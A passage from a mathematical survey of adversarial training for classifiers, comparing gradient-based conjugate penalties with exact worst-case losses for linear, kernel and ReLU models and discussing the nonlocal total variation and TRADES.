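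If $F$ is not convex, the left-hand side of the identity is still at least the right-hand side, as Singer points out. But $F^*(g)$ can be larger than $-L(x)$, in which case $v=g$ contributes less than $L(x)+h^*(g)$ and the lower bound no longer follows.

### Concave losses and the robust counterpart

A concave $F$ lies below its tangent, so $F(\delta)\le L(x)+\langle g,\delta\rangle$. Subtracting $h(\delta)$ and taking the supremum of both sides gives

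$$\sup_{\delta}\{F(\delta)-h(\delta)\}\;\le\;L(x)+h^*(g)$$

The penalty is now an upper bound. If $F$ is affine (linear plus a constant), it is both convex and concave, so the upper and lower bounds are equal and the penalty is exact. With a hard budget, the required convexity or concavity only has to hold inside the ball, because the attacker can't leave it.

There is a well-known theorem in robust optimisation that looks like Toland–Singer duality but needs the opposite curvature. Robust optimisation looks for decisions that satisfy a constraint for every value of some uncertain data. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial (2012), in *Deriving robust counterparts of nonlinear uncertain inequalities*, considered constraints that are concave in the uncertain data, which range over a convex, compact set. In the notation used here, with $h$ the indicator of that set, their theorem is

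$$\max_{\delta}\{F(\delta)-h(\delta)\}=\min_{v}\{h^*(v)-F_*(v)\},\qquad F_*(v)=\inf_{\delta}\{\langle v,\delta\rangle-F(\delta)\}$$

The reformulation also requires a mild regularity condition. One term on the right depends only on the set and the other only on the constraint, so a modeller can change the set or the constraint without recomputing the other's term. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) builds on the same theorem and makes the same concavity assumption.

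The right-hand side is a minimum over $v$, whereas Toland–Singer has a supremum, so every $v$ gives an upper bound. Ben-Tal and colleagues observe that this still holds when $F$ is not concave. Certified bounds for deep networks therefore use any convenient $v$. But if $F$ is the square of a nonconstant linear function, $F_*(v)$ is $-\infty$ for every $v$, so the upper bound is infinite and therefore useless.

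Ben-Tal and colleagues also noticed an obstacle that applies to adversarial training. If an error $a$ is added directly to a decision $x$, then $f(x+a)$ can't be convex in $x$ and concave in $a$ unless $f$ is linear. A linear classifier has much the same problem. Its loss is a convex function of $\langle w,x+\delta\rangle$, so it is convex in the weights $w$, which is desirable for training, but also convex in $\delta$. The robust-counterpart theorem requires concavity in $\delta$, whereas Toland–Singer duality uses convexity.

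### Linear models: the norm goes inside the loss

Maximising a convex function over a ball is hard in general. For a linear model it is easy because the attacker can affect only one number. As $\delta$ ranges over the ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the change in the score, $\langle w,\delta\rangle$, takes every value from $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ to $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends. Writing $\rho=\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ for the largest change in the score,

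$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\langle w,x+\delta\rangle)=\max\big\{\ell(\langle w,x\rangle-\rho),\;\ell(\langle w,x\rangle+\rho)\big\}$$

for any closed convex function $\ell$ that is finite everywhere. This is Theorem 4 of Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*. Their proof goes through the conjugate of $\ell$ and is the Toland–Singer argument with a single slope $u$ in place of the vector $v$:

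$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\langle w,x+\delta\rangle)=\sup_{u}\big\{u\langle w,x\rangle+|u|\rho-\ell^*(u)\big\}$$

The exact answer and the conjugate penalty both contain the dual norm of the weights, but in the exact answer the norm is inside the loss, while the penalty is added to the loss. The table compares the two for three common losses. For regression, $r$ is the residual (the target minus the prediction). For classification with labels $y=\pm1$, $m$ is the margin ($y$ times the score), which is positive when the prediction is correct.

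| Loss | Exact worst case | Clean loss plus conjugate penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, $r^2$ | $(\lvert r\rvert+\rho)^2$ | $r^2+2\rho\lvert r\rvert$ |
| Hinge, $\max(0,1-m)$ | $\max(0,1-m+\rho)$ | $1-m+\rho$ if $m<1$, and $0$ if $m>1$ |
| Logistic, $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | $\log(1+e^{-m+\rho})$ | $\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho/(1+e^{m})$ |

In regression, the attacker pushes the prediction further from the target, so the absolute residual grows by $\rho$. In classification, the hinge and logistic losses fall as the margin grows, so the attacker lowers the margin by $\rho$. The last column comes from the loss gradient, which is $-2rw$ for the squared loss, $-yw$ for the hinge loss when $m<1$, and $-yw/(1+e^m)$ for the logistic loss.

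For example, a linear model with squared loss has a clean residual of 2 and weights with $\ell_1$ norm 3, and the attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon=0.1$. The attack can change the residual by at most $\rho=0.1\times3=0.3$, so the exact worst-case loss is $2.3^2=5.29$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has $\ell_1$ norm $2\times2\times3=12$, so the gradient penalty is $0.1\times12=1.2$. Adding this to the clean loss of 4 gives 5.20, which is $\rho^2=0.09$ below the exact value. In the dual form, the worst-case loss is the maximum of $2.3u-u^2/4$ over slopes $u$. The maximum is 5.29, at $u=4.6$, which is the slope of the squared loss at the attacked residual. At $u=4$, the slope at the clean residual, the expression equals 5.20, the same value the gradient penalty gives.

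For the hinge loss, the penalty is exact whenever $m<1$, because the loss is linear for all margins below 1. It fails when the margin is between 1 and $1+\rho$. For example, a point with $m=1.1$ and $\rho=0.3$ has a worst-case loss of 0.2, but its clean loss and gradient are both zero, so the linearised objective is also zero.

The logistic loss has no such kink, and the two columns nearly agree for small $\rho$. With $m=2$ and $\rho=0.3$, they are 0.168 and 0.163. But with $m=5$ and $\rho=5$, the attacker can move the point to the decision boundary, where the loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$, while the linearised objective gives 0.04. This gap arises because the model's prediction on the clean input is so confident that the loss has almost no gradient there to penalise.

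A soft penalty can do worse than this. Take the squared loss with the cost $\|\delta\|_2^2/(4\varepsilon)$, and let $q=4\varepsilon\|w\|_2^2$. Changing the score by $t$ costs at least $t^2/q$, so the attacker maximises $(|r|+t)^2-t^2/q$. For $q<1$ the maximum is

$$\frac{r^2}{1-q}=r^2(1+q+q^2+\cdots)$$

and the clean loss plus the conjugate penalty is $r^2(1+q)$, the first two terms of the series. At $q=0.5$ that means $1.5r^2$ where the truth is $2r^2$. If $q>1$, the attacker's gain is unlimited, which is the case that Finlay and Oberman's curvature condition rules out.

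The theorem needs a convex loss. In an appendix, Ribeiro and colleagues apply it to principal component analysis, a method for compressing data, using the loss $-z^2$, where $z$ is the projection of a data point onto a direction $p$. They get a worst case of $-(|z|-\varepsilon\|p\|_*)^2$. But $-z^2$ is concave, so its maximum over an interval can lie in the interior. If $|z|<\varepsilon\|p\|_*$, the attacker can set the projection to zero, and the worst case is 0.

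### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the attacker affects several score differences at once, so the closed form no longer applies. Suppose a linear classifier has one weight vector $w_k$ per class. If $a_k$ is the score of class $k$ minus the score of the correct class $y$, and $d_k=w_k-w_y$, then the cross-entropy is $\log\sum_k e^{a_k}$, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes each $a_k$ by $\langle d_k,\delta\rangle$.

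This loss is convex in $\delta$, so duality still applies. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials has a standard dual form, a maximum over probability vectors $p$:

$$\log\sum_k e^{a_k}=\max_{p}\Big\{\sum_k p_ka_k+H(p)\Big\},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Adding the perturbation and maximising over $\delta$ before $p$ gives the exact worst case:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}F(\delta)=\max_{p}\Big\{\sum_k p_ka_k+H(p)+\varepsilon\Big\|\sum_k p_kd_k\Big\|_*\Big\}$$

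The first two terms are concave in $p$ and the norm is convex, so this is no easier to maximise in general than the original. It does give a bound on each side. If $p$ is the vector of class probabilities that the model assigns to the clean input, then $\sum_kp_kd_k$ is the loss gradient $g$, and the expression equals $L(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_*$. That is the conjugate penalty, as a lower bound. For an upper bound, the triangle inequality replaces the norm of the sum with $\sum_kp_k\|d_k\|_*$. The maximum over $p$ then has a closed form again:

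$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}F(\delta)\le\log\sum_k e^{a_k+\varepsilon\|d_k\|_*}$$

This upper bound assumes the attacker can reduce every margin by the maximum amount at once, even if each class requires a different perturbation. Suppose the input is a single pixel and three classes have equal scores. Relative to the correct class's score, raising the pixel by 1 raises one wrong class's score by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. With $\varepsilon=1$, the true worst-case loss is $\log(1+e+e^{-1})\approx1.41$, while the upper bound is $\log(1+2e)\approx1.86$. The lower bound equals the clean loss, $\log3\approx1.10$, because the two wrong classes' contributions to the gradient cancel, making it zero.

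With two classes there is only one margin, so the upper bound is exact. It is also exact for any number of classes when a single perturbation is the worst for every margin. Treating the margins separately also gives an exact test of whether the attacker can cause a mistake. The classifier is safe at $x$ exactly when $-a_k>\varepsilon\|d_k\|_*$ for every wrong class $k$, since the attacker needs to overturn only one margin.

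### ReLU networks inside one linear region

A ReLU network is affine on each of many regions of input space. Within a region, every hidden unit stays on the same side of its kink. If the whole ball of permitted perturbations lies in one region, a binary classifier's score $z$ satisfies $z(x+\delta)=z(x)+\langle\nabla z(x),\delta\rangle$ exactly, for every $\delta$ the attacker may choose. The network might as well be a linear model with weights $\nabla z(x)$, and with the logistic loss its worst case is

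$$\log\big(1+e^{-m+\varepsilon\|\nabla z(x)\|_*}\big)$$

So linearising the *loss* introduces an error even here, where linearising the *network* does not. The conjugate penalty is a lower bound, with the same error as in the table. To get an exact formula, one has to take the gradient of the score and put its norm inside the loss.

It is easy to check whether the ball fits inside the region at any one input. Let $z_j(x)$ be the input to hidden unit $j$. With the on-off pattern of the other units held fixed, the distance from $x$ to that unit's kink, in the norm of the attack, is $|z_j(x)|/\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_*$. The ball fits if this distance is at least $\varepsilon$ for every unit. If even one unit has value 0.02 and a gradient of dual norm 1, the ball does not fit at $\varepsilon=0.03$. A network with many thousands of units is likely to have a unit that close to its kink at any given image.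 For a penalty to stay exact when the ball crosses into other regions, the loss must be changed to the $\ell_1$ loss, and the penalty must be something other than a gradient norm.

### Different objectives with the same minimiser

The comparisons so far are between values of the objective at fixed weights. Training returns only the weights that minimise the objective, and two objectives with different values can have the same minimiser. A small error in the objective can also change the minimiser completely.

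Linear regression shows both. By the table, adversarial training minimises the average of $(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*)^2$ over the $n$ training points. Suppose there are more features than data points, and the rows of the data matrix $X$ are linearly independent. Many weight vectors then fit the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm minimises the adversarial objective if and only if the budget is positive and at most

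$$\bar\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty}$$

where $\hat\alpha$ maximises $\alpha^\top y$ among vectors with $\|X^\top\alpha\|\le1$.

A dataset with one point shows where the threshold comes from. Let the input have $\ell_2$ length 1 and the target be 1, and let the weights be $a$ times the input. The square root of the adversarial objective is $|1-a|+\varepsilon|a|$, which is a straight line with slope $\varepsilon-1$ between $a=0$ and $a=1$. The minimum is therefore at $a=1$, a perfect fit, for $\varepsilon<1$, and jumps to $a=0$ for $\varepsilon>1$. The same jump appeared in simulations with 60 data points and 200 features, where the training error dropped abruptly at the predicted threshold. Ridge regression adds a multiple of $\|w\|_2^2$ to the squared error, and the Lasso adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$. Both approach a perfect fit only as that multiple goes to zero.

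The conjugate penalty does not capture this effect. The gradient of the squared loss is $-2rw$, so both the gradient and the penalty vanish at a perfect fit. The linearised objective is therefore zero at every perfect fit, whatever the budget and however large the weights. Linearising drops the term $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$, which is the one that picks out the smallest weights. That term contributed only 0.09 out of 5.29 in the earlier example.

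With fewer features than data points, things go better for simple penalties. Expanding the adversarial objective gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\varepsilon\|w\|_*\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

The middle term is hard to handle because it multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the residuals. Ribeiro and colleagues assume that each feature averages zero over the dataset, that all targets are positive, and that the adversarially trained weights are small enough for every residual to be positive. Under these assumptions, the average absolute residual equals the average target, which is constant, so the objective becomes squared error plus an increasing function of $\|w\|_*$. Its minimiser is also a Lasso solution for an $\ell_\infty$ attack and a ridge solution for an $\ell_2$ attack, though there is no closed formula for the matching penalty weight.

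These conditions are less demanding than they look because the model has no intercept, so its predictions average zero while the targets are all positive. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with 10 variables each, the Lasso and $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training gave almost the same coefficients as regularisation strength varied, even in the range where the conditions fail. Ribeiro and colleagues explain this with an approximate version of the result for features distributed symmetrically around zero.

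The middle term makes the budget easier to choose than the Lasso's penalty weight. A good penalty weight grows with the standard deviation of the noise in the targets, which is usually unknown. In adversarial training, the residuals already reflect that scale, and Ribeiro and colleagues get an error bound of the same order with a budget that doesn't depend on the noise level.

### Attackers with a shared budget

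An added norm penalty can be exact if the attacker has a different kind of budget. The classic case is the support vector machine, a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss plus a penalty on its weights. In *Robustness and regularization of support vector machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009) showed that the penalty is exact when the attacker has a single budget $c$ to divide freely among the training points, provided that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly.

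Moving a point by a distance $t$ raises its hinge loss by at most $t\|w\|_*$, so the attacker gains at most $c\|w\|_*$ in total. Since the data are not separable, at least one point is on the wrong side of the boundary or right on it, whatever the weights. Spending the whole budget on that point achieves the maximum. The worst-case total is therefore

$$\sum_i\max(0,1-m_i)+c\|w\|_*$$

with the norm outside the loss. A support vector machine with this penalty is exactly a robust classifier. (The textbook version squares the norm, which gives the same family of solutions under a different weighting.) With a separate budget for each point, the norm goes back inside the hinge. A shared budget is already a simple way to let the attacker shift the whole data distribution, a setting in which Lipschitz penalties play the part of gradient penalties.

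In regression, the attacker can coordinate across the dataset by choosing one matrix $\Delta$ to add to $X$. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2018), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization in linear and matrix regression*, measure the fit by a norm of the whole vector of residuals and the weights by another norm, $\|w\|_b$. The budget $\lambda$ limits how far $\Delta$ can move the predictions, relative to $\|w\|_b$. In this case

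$$\max_{\Delta}\|y-(X+\Delta)w\|=\|y-Xw\|+\lambda\|w\|_b$$

The triangle inequality gives an upper bound. The attacker reaches it by picking a $\Delta$ that moves every prediction away from its target in proportion to its residual, so that the added error points in the same direction as the original error.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor also showed in 2008 that if the $\ell_2$ norm of each column of $\Delta$ is limited, which restricts the total change to one feature across all data points, the worst case is $\|y-Xw\|_2+\lambda\|w\|_1$, the objective of the square-root Lasso. If the limit applies to each row instead, so that every data point has its own limit, Ribeiro and colleagues show that the minimisers are those of ordinary adversarial training. All of these reformulations are exact without linearising the loss, because the loss is a norm, or a hinge on its sloping side, and the attacker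 can always push along a direction in which it is already linear.

### Kernel methods

Recent work extends the closed form to some nonlinear models. A kernel method maps each input $x$ to a feature vector $\phi(x)$, possibly with infinitely many entries, and learns a function that is linear in those features, $f(x)=\langle f,\phi(x)\rangle$. The kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors, and it is all that the algorithm needs to compute. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker perturb the features instead of the input. For the squared loss and a perturbation $d$ with norm at most $\varepsilon$, the linear result carries over unchanged:

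$$\max_{\|d\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\langle f,\phi(x)+d\rangle\big)^2=\big(|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\|f\|\big)^2$$

The reformulation is exact for an attack on the features and an upper bound for an attack on the input. Changing the input to $x+\delta$ moves the features to $\phi(x+\delta)$. If that point is within $\varepsilon$ of $\phi(x)$, an attacker who perturbs the features directly could reach it too. The feature attacker can also reach points that don't correspond to any input, so the bound is generally loose.

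How much protection it gives in input space depends on the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2}$, moving the input by a distance $t$ moves the features by $\sqrt{2-2e^{-\gamma t^2}}$. The bound therefore covers every perturbation with

$$\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{\frac1\gamma\log\frac{2}{2-\varepsilon^2}}$$

at least for $\varepsilon^2<2$. (The paper's table has $\varepsilon$ where this formula has $\varepsilon^2$, which for small budgets overstates the protection.) With $\gamma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the guaranteed radius is about 0.07.

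The resulting training problem is convex, and Ribeiro and colleagues solve it by repeatedly fitting a weighted kernel ridge regression. Without approximation, each fit takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points. With a default budget and no tuning, the method often predicted about as well on clean data as kernel ridge regression with a penalty weight chosen by cross-validation.

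## Is there an exact penalty for nonlinear classifiers?

The exact formulas for linear models require knowing how far an attacker can move the model's score. For a deep network that distance is unknown, and linearising the loss only approximates it. But with two classes and a suitable loss, the worst-case loss of any classifier, linear or not, equals the clean loss plus a penalty. This penalty measures how far the output can move anywhere in the ball of permitted perturbations, whereas the conjugate penalty uses only the gradient at the centre.

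### The identity for two classes

Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, the classifier's output $f(x)$ is the probability it assigns to label 1, and the loss is $|f(x)-y|$. When $y=0$ the loss is $f(x)$, so the attacker raises the output as far as possible:

$$\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|f(x+\delta)-0|=f(x)+\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}f(x+\delta)-f(x)\Big]$$

When $y=1$ the loss is $1-f(x)$, so the attacker lowers the output:

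$$\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|f(x+\delta)-1|=\big(1-f(x)\big)+\Big[f(x)-\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

In both lines the first term is the clean loss, and the bracket is the furthest the attacker can move the output towards the wrong label. The average of the brackets over the data, divided by $\varepsilon$, is the nonlocal total variation $\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f)$. Therefore

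$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|f(x+\delta)-y|\Big]=\mathbb{E}\,|f(x)-y|+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f)$$

*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) proved this for classifiers that output only 0 or 1, and the same algebra covers outputs in between. $f$ doesn't have to be continuous, but it must stay between 0 and 1. If the output could fall from 0 to $-0.5$ at a point with label 0, the loss would rise by 0.5 while the bracket stayed at zero.

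For example, take inputs with a single feature, a budget of $\varepsilon=0.1$, and a classifier that outputs 1 for $x\ge0$ and 0 otherwise. Its losses on five training points are:

| $x$ | Label | Clean loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average loss rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so the penalty is 0.2 and the nonlocal total variation is 2. The whole increase comes from the point at −0.05, which the attacker can push across the step. The point at 0.3 is already misclassified, so attacking it does not raise the loss. The slope of $f$ is zero at all five points, so the conjugate penalty is zero even though the attack raises the loss. If the step is moved to 0.07, the attacker cannot push the points at −0.05 and 0.2 across it, and the worst-case loss falls to 0.2.

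### The search remains

The identity rewrites the inner maximisation but does not solve it. Computing the penalty at an input still requires finding the highest or lowest output over the ball, which is the same problem the attacker faces. Running PGD gives a lower bound on the penalty, as it does on the worst-case loss.

The supremum also complicates the outer minimisation. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, point out that Danskin's theorem justifies the usual gradient step only if a single perturbation attains the supremum, and they consider this too strong an assumption for most real problems. If two perturbations tie, a step that lowers the loss at one can raise it at the other. Mądry and colleagues used the theorem to guarantee that any worst perturbation gives a direction of improvement, but this guarantee needs the same condition.

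The lowest worst-case loss that any classifier could achieve can be computed without a search. If two points with opposite labels are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, their balls overlap. Whatever the classifier outputs in the overlap, the worst-case losses of the two points add up to at least 1. Bungert and colleagues recall a theorem from optimal transport that makes this bound exact. For $n$ equally weighted points, the lowest average worst-case loss is the largest number of such pairs with no point in common, divided by $n$. In the example, only the points at 0.2 and 0.3 form a pair, so no classifier can achieve an average worst-case loss below 0.2, and the step at 0.07 is optimal. The theorem gives a benchmark for a network, but it doesn't provide a way to train one.

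### The penalty as a perimeter

For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, let $A$ be the set of inputs it labels 1. The attacker gains 1 on a correctly classified point that lies within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary and nothing on any other point, so

$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f)=\frac1\varepsilon\Big[P\big(y=0,\;x\notin A,\;\mathrm{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon\big)+P\big(y=1,\;x\in A,\;\mathrm{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\big)\Big]$$

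where $A^c$ is the set of inputs labelled 0. The two events describe strips of width $\varepsilon$ on either side of the boundary. The area of a thin strip divided by its width is roughly its length, which is why Bungert and colleagues call this quantity a nonlocal perimeter. It is a weighted length, because a stretch of boundary costs more where the data are dense and nothing where there are none. (They use open balls, which avoids some measure-theoretic problems, hence the strict inequalities.)

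Distance to the boundary is measured in the attack's norm, so the strip's Euclidean width depends on the boundary's direction. For a straight boundary with unit normal $n$, the width is $\varepsilon\|n\|_*$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack in two dimensions, this is $\varepsilon$ for a boundary parallel to an axis and $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ for a diagonal one. If the data are evenly spread, the penalty per unit length is therefore about 41% larger for the diagonal boundary. The dual norm appears here even though nothing has been linearised.

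Classifiers with outputs between 0 and 1 reduce to this case. For each threshold $t$, let $f_t$ output 1 where $f(x)\ge t$ and 0 elsewhere. Both the clean loss and the nonlocal total variation of $f$ are the averages of those of $f_t$ over all $t$ from 0 to 1. At least one $f_t$ therefore does as well as $f$ or better, so allowing intermediate outputs does not lower the minimum. Allowing them makes the problem convex in $f$, because the clean loss is linear in $f$ and the nonlocal total variation is a supremum of linear functions, which is convex.

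Bungert and colleagues use this convexity to study the optimal classifiers. Under Euclidean attacks with any positive budget, at least one optimal classifier has a smooth boundary, meaning the boundary is locally the graph of a continuously differentiable function. This is true even for a finite dataset, on which ordinary training could pick an arbitrarily jagged boundary. But they minimise over all possible classifiers. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so training a network on the same objective is still a non-convex problem.

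### What happens as the budget shrinks

For a differentiable $f$ and a small budget, the output can rise or fall by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_*$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ and taking the limit gives

$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f)\;\to\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_*$$

With the loss $|f(x)-y|$, the loss gradient is $\nabla f(x)$ for label 0 and $-\nabla f(x)$ for label 1. The conjugate penalty is therefore $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_*$, which equals the exact penalty to first order. The loss gradient is also the saliency map for label 1 up to sign, without the confidence factor that cross-entropy introduces.

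This limit holds for one fixed classifier, whereas training produces a different classifier for each budget. Pointwise convergence of the objectives does not determine how their minimisers behave. For example, if $f_n$ equals 0 at $1/n$ and 1 everywhere else on the real line, then $f_n$ converges pointwise to the constant function 1. The minimisers $1/n$ converge to 0, but the limit function is no smaller at 0 than anywhere else.

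Gamma-convergence is a type of limit designed for studying minimisers. A sequence of objectives Gamma-converges to a limit objective if two conditions hold. First, along any convergent sequence of candidates, the objective values must not end up below the limit objective's value at the point the candidates converge to. Second, for every point, some sequence of candidates converging to it must have objective values that converge to the limit objective's value there. In the example, the Gamma-limit is 1 everywhere except at 0, where it is 0. If the minimisers also stay within a compact set, any limit they approach minimises the limit objective.

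*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2024) established this kind of limit for the nonlocal total variation on open regions of Euclidean space. Bungert and Schmitt summarise the limit as an ordinary, local total variation, weighted by the data density when the class densities are continuous. For Lipschitz classifiers, it is the average dual norm of the gradient given above, which *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) uses. The limit also applies to classifiers that jump, where it measures the weighted length of the boundary.

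The penalty is multiplied by $\varepsilon$, so its influence shrinks with the budget, and in the limit it only breaks ties between classifiers with equal clean loss. The robust classifiers approach one with the smallest total variation among those with the lowest possible clean loss.

None of this bounds the error at a fixed budget such as 8/255, where the robust optimum may have lower clean accuracy than the best standard classifier. That cannot happen in the limit. Bungert and colleagues give the example of two points, at −1 and 1, with opposite labels. A step classifier with its threshold between them has no clean error. With a budget of 1.5, the balls around the points overlap, so the lowest average worst-case loss is 1/2, which a constant classifier achieves. Lunk and colleagues credit Morris and Murray (2026) with a quantitative version of the convergence result, but it also assumes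 a known data distribution and unrestricted classifiers.

Finite datasets are a further problem. In the five-point example, the original step at 0 has a nonlocal total variation of 2 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ but 0 at any budget below 0.05, because no correctly classified point is that close to the step. A very steep continuous classifier behaves similarly. Its average gradient norm over the whole distribution reflects the boundary because a few inputs have enormous gradients, but a training set may contain none of those inputs. Lunk and colleagues' theorem on sparse saliency maps, which covers two-layer networks trained on finite samples, therefore requires the budget to shrink slowly as the dataset grows.

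### The dual of the nonlocal total variation

The conjugates of the earlier penalties treat the cost as a function of the perturbation. Bungert and Schmitt instead keep the data and the budget fixed and dualise $\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f)$ as a function of the classifier $f$. They start from the observation that the maximum of a continuous $f$ over a ball is also the highest average of $f$ under any probability distribution on the ball, since the best distribution puts all its weight on a maximiser. Choosing a distribution $m_x$ for every input $x$ gives a random walk, each step of which moves a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. With one random walk for each label,

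$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f)=\max_{m^0,\,m^1}\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim m^0_x}f(x')-f(x)&\text{if }y=0\\[2pt] f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim m^1_x}f(x')&\text{if }y=1\end{cases}$$

The random walks are the dual variables. In the language of adversarial training, each is a randomised attack.

For fixed random walks, the right-hand side is the integral of $f$ against a signed measure, so it is linear in $f$. For label 0, this measure is the probability arriving at each place minus the probability leaving it, all divided by $\varepsilon$. For label 1, the signs are reversed. $\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon$ is therefore the support function of the set of all such measures. On a compact space, Bungert and Schmitt prove that this set is convex and closed, so the conjugate of $\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon$ is its indicator function, just as the conjugate of a norm is the indicator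 of the dual unit ball. This result covers ordinary image classifiers, because images with pixel values from 0 to 1 form a compact space and ReLU networks are continuous.

They also treat discontinuous classifiers, such as the step, on a separable metric space. In this setting, they assume that both class distributions have densities relative to a common reference measure, and they require the dual variables to have densities too. Such a distribution can't put all its weight on one point, so usually no dual variable attains the supremum. For example, on the interval from −1 to 1 with $\varepsilon=1$ and $f(x)=1-|x|$, every ball contains the peak at 0, so the best attack moves every label-0 point exactly there. Dual variables with densities can only approximate this attack by concentrating ever more tightly around 0.

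Here the dual mainly serves to describe the subgradients of the penalty. If a continuous $f$ has a unique maximizer and minimizer in every ball, there is only one subgradient. It compares each label-0 point with the maximizer in its ball and each label-1 point with the minimizer, and these maximizers and minimizers are the adversarial examples. Adding the derivative of the clean loss cancels the terms at the clean points and leaves the usual adversarial training step. When several perturbations tie for the worst case, the subgradients include averages over them, and lowering the worst case may require one of these averages.

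Bungert and Schmitt hope the dual will lead to faster training. In image denoising, a similar formula for the classical total variation led to primal–dual algorithms, which alternate between updating the image and updating the dual variable. Bungert and Schmitt leave such an algorithm for adversarial training to future work and report no experiments. For image data, the dual variable would consist of one distribution per training image, each over a ball with thousands of dimensions, so a practical method would need a compact way to represent these distributions.

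### Cross-entropy and TRADES

Any loss can be written as the clean loss plus the increase that an attack causes. For the absolute loss this increase equals the movement of $f$, but for most other losses it doesn't. Bungert and colleagues work it out for cross-entropy, where the increase at a point with label 1 is

$$\log f(x)-\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\log f(x+\delta)$$

This is the change in $\log f$. Cross-entropy rises by 0.59 if an attack lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.5, and by 1.61 if it lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1. The absolute loss rises by 0.4 in both cases. Averaging over thresholds does not work for cross-entropy, so the penalty can no longer be interpreted as a perimeter, and allowing intermediate outputs may change the minimum.

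For two classes, the exact cross-entropy formula for linear models extends to any classifier. The worst-case loss is $\log(1+e^{-m+D(x)})$, where $D(x)$ is the most the margin $m$ can fall within the ball. For a deep network, finding $D(x)$ again requires a search.

Switching to the absolute loss gives the identity but makes training harder. When the output $f$ comes from a sigmoid, the derivative of this loss with respect to the score has size $f(1-f)$, which is nearly zero when the classifier is confidently wrong. The derivative of cross-entropy has size close to 1 there, so training keeps correcting such mistakes. Having more than two classes is less of an obstacle. With the loss $1-f_y(x)$, where $f_y$ is the probability of the correct class, the increase in loss is exactly the largest fall in $f_y$.

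TRADES, a training method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, also adds to the clean loss a penalty on how much the output changes within the ball. Lunk and colleagues describe the objective with the nonlocal total variation as very similar to TRADES, and write that both coincide with adversarial training for the absolute loss. For TRADES this needs a qualification, because its penalty ignores the label and counts movement in either direction. With absolute differences throughout, its objective at one point is

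$$|f(x)-y|+\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|$$

By the triangle inequality, the TRADES objective is at least the worst-case loss. The two are equal when the largest movement is towards the wrong label, as it must be if $f(x)=y$. Suppose instead that a point with label 0 has an output of 0.5, which the attacker can move to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6. The worst-case loss is 0.6, but the TRADES objective is 0.9 because it also penalises movement towards the correct label. The usual implementation of TRADES departs further from the identity. It uses cross-entropy as the clean loss and a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) as the penalty, with an adjustable weight between them.

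## How large is the error for a real network?

Computing the conjugate penalty takes one gradient, instead of the search that the exact penalty requires for a nonlinear classifier. The resulting error depends on how fast the loss gradient changes inside the ball of permitted perturbations. If the loss is smooth, a standard bound limits this error. The loss of a ReLU network is not smooth, so the bound does not apply, and the linearisation error can range from negligible to larger than the loss itself, depending on how the network was trained.

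### A bound for smooth losses

Suppose the loss gradient is $\lambda$-Lipschitz in $\ell_2$, meaning that it changes by at most $\lambda t$ between any two inputs a distance $t$ apart. Integrating the gradient along the line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ gives

$$L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\langle g,\delta\rangle=\int_0^1\langle\nabla L(x+t\delta)-g,\;\delta\rangle\,dt$$

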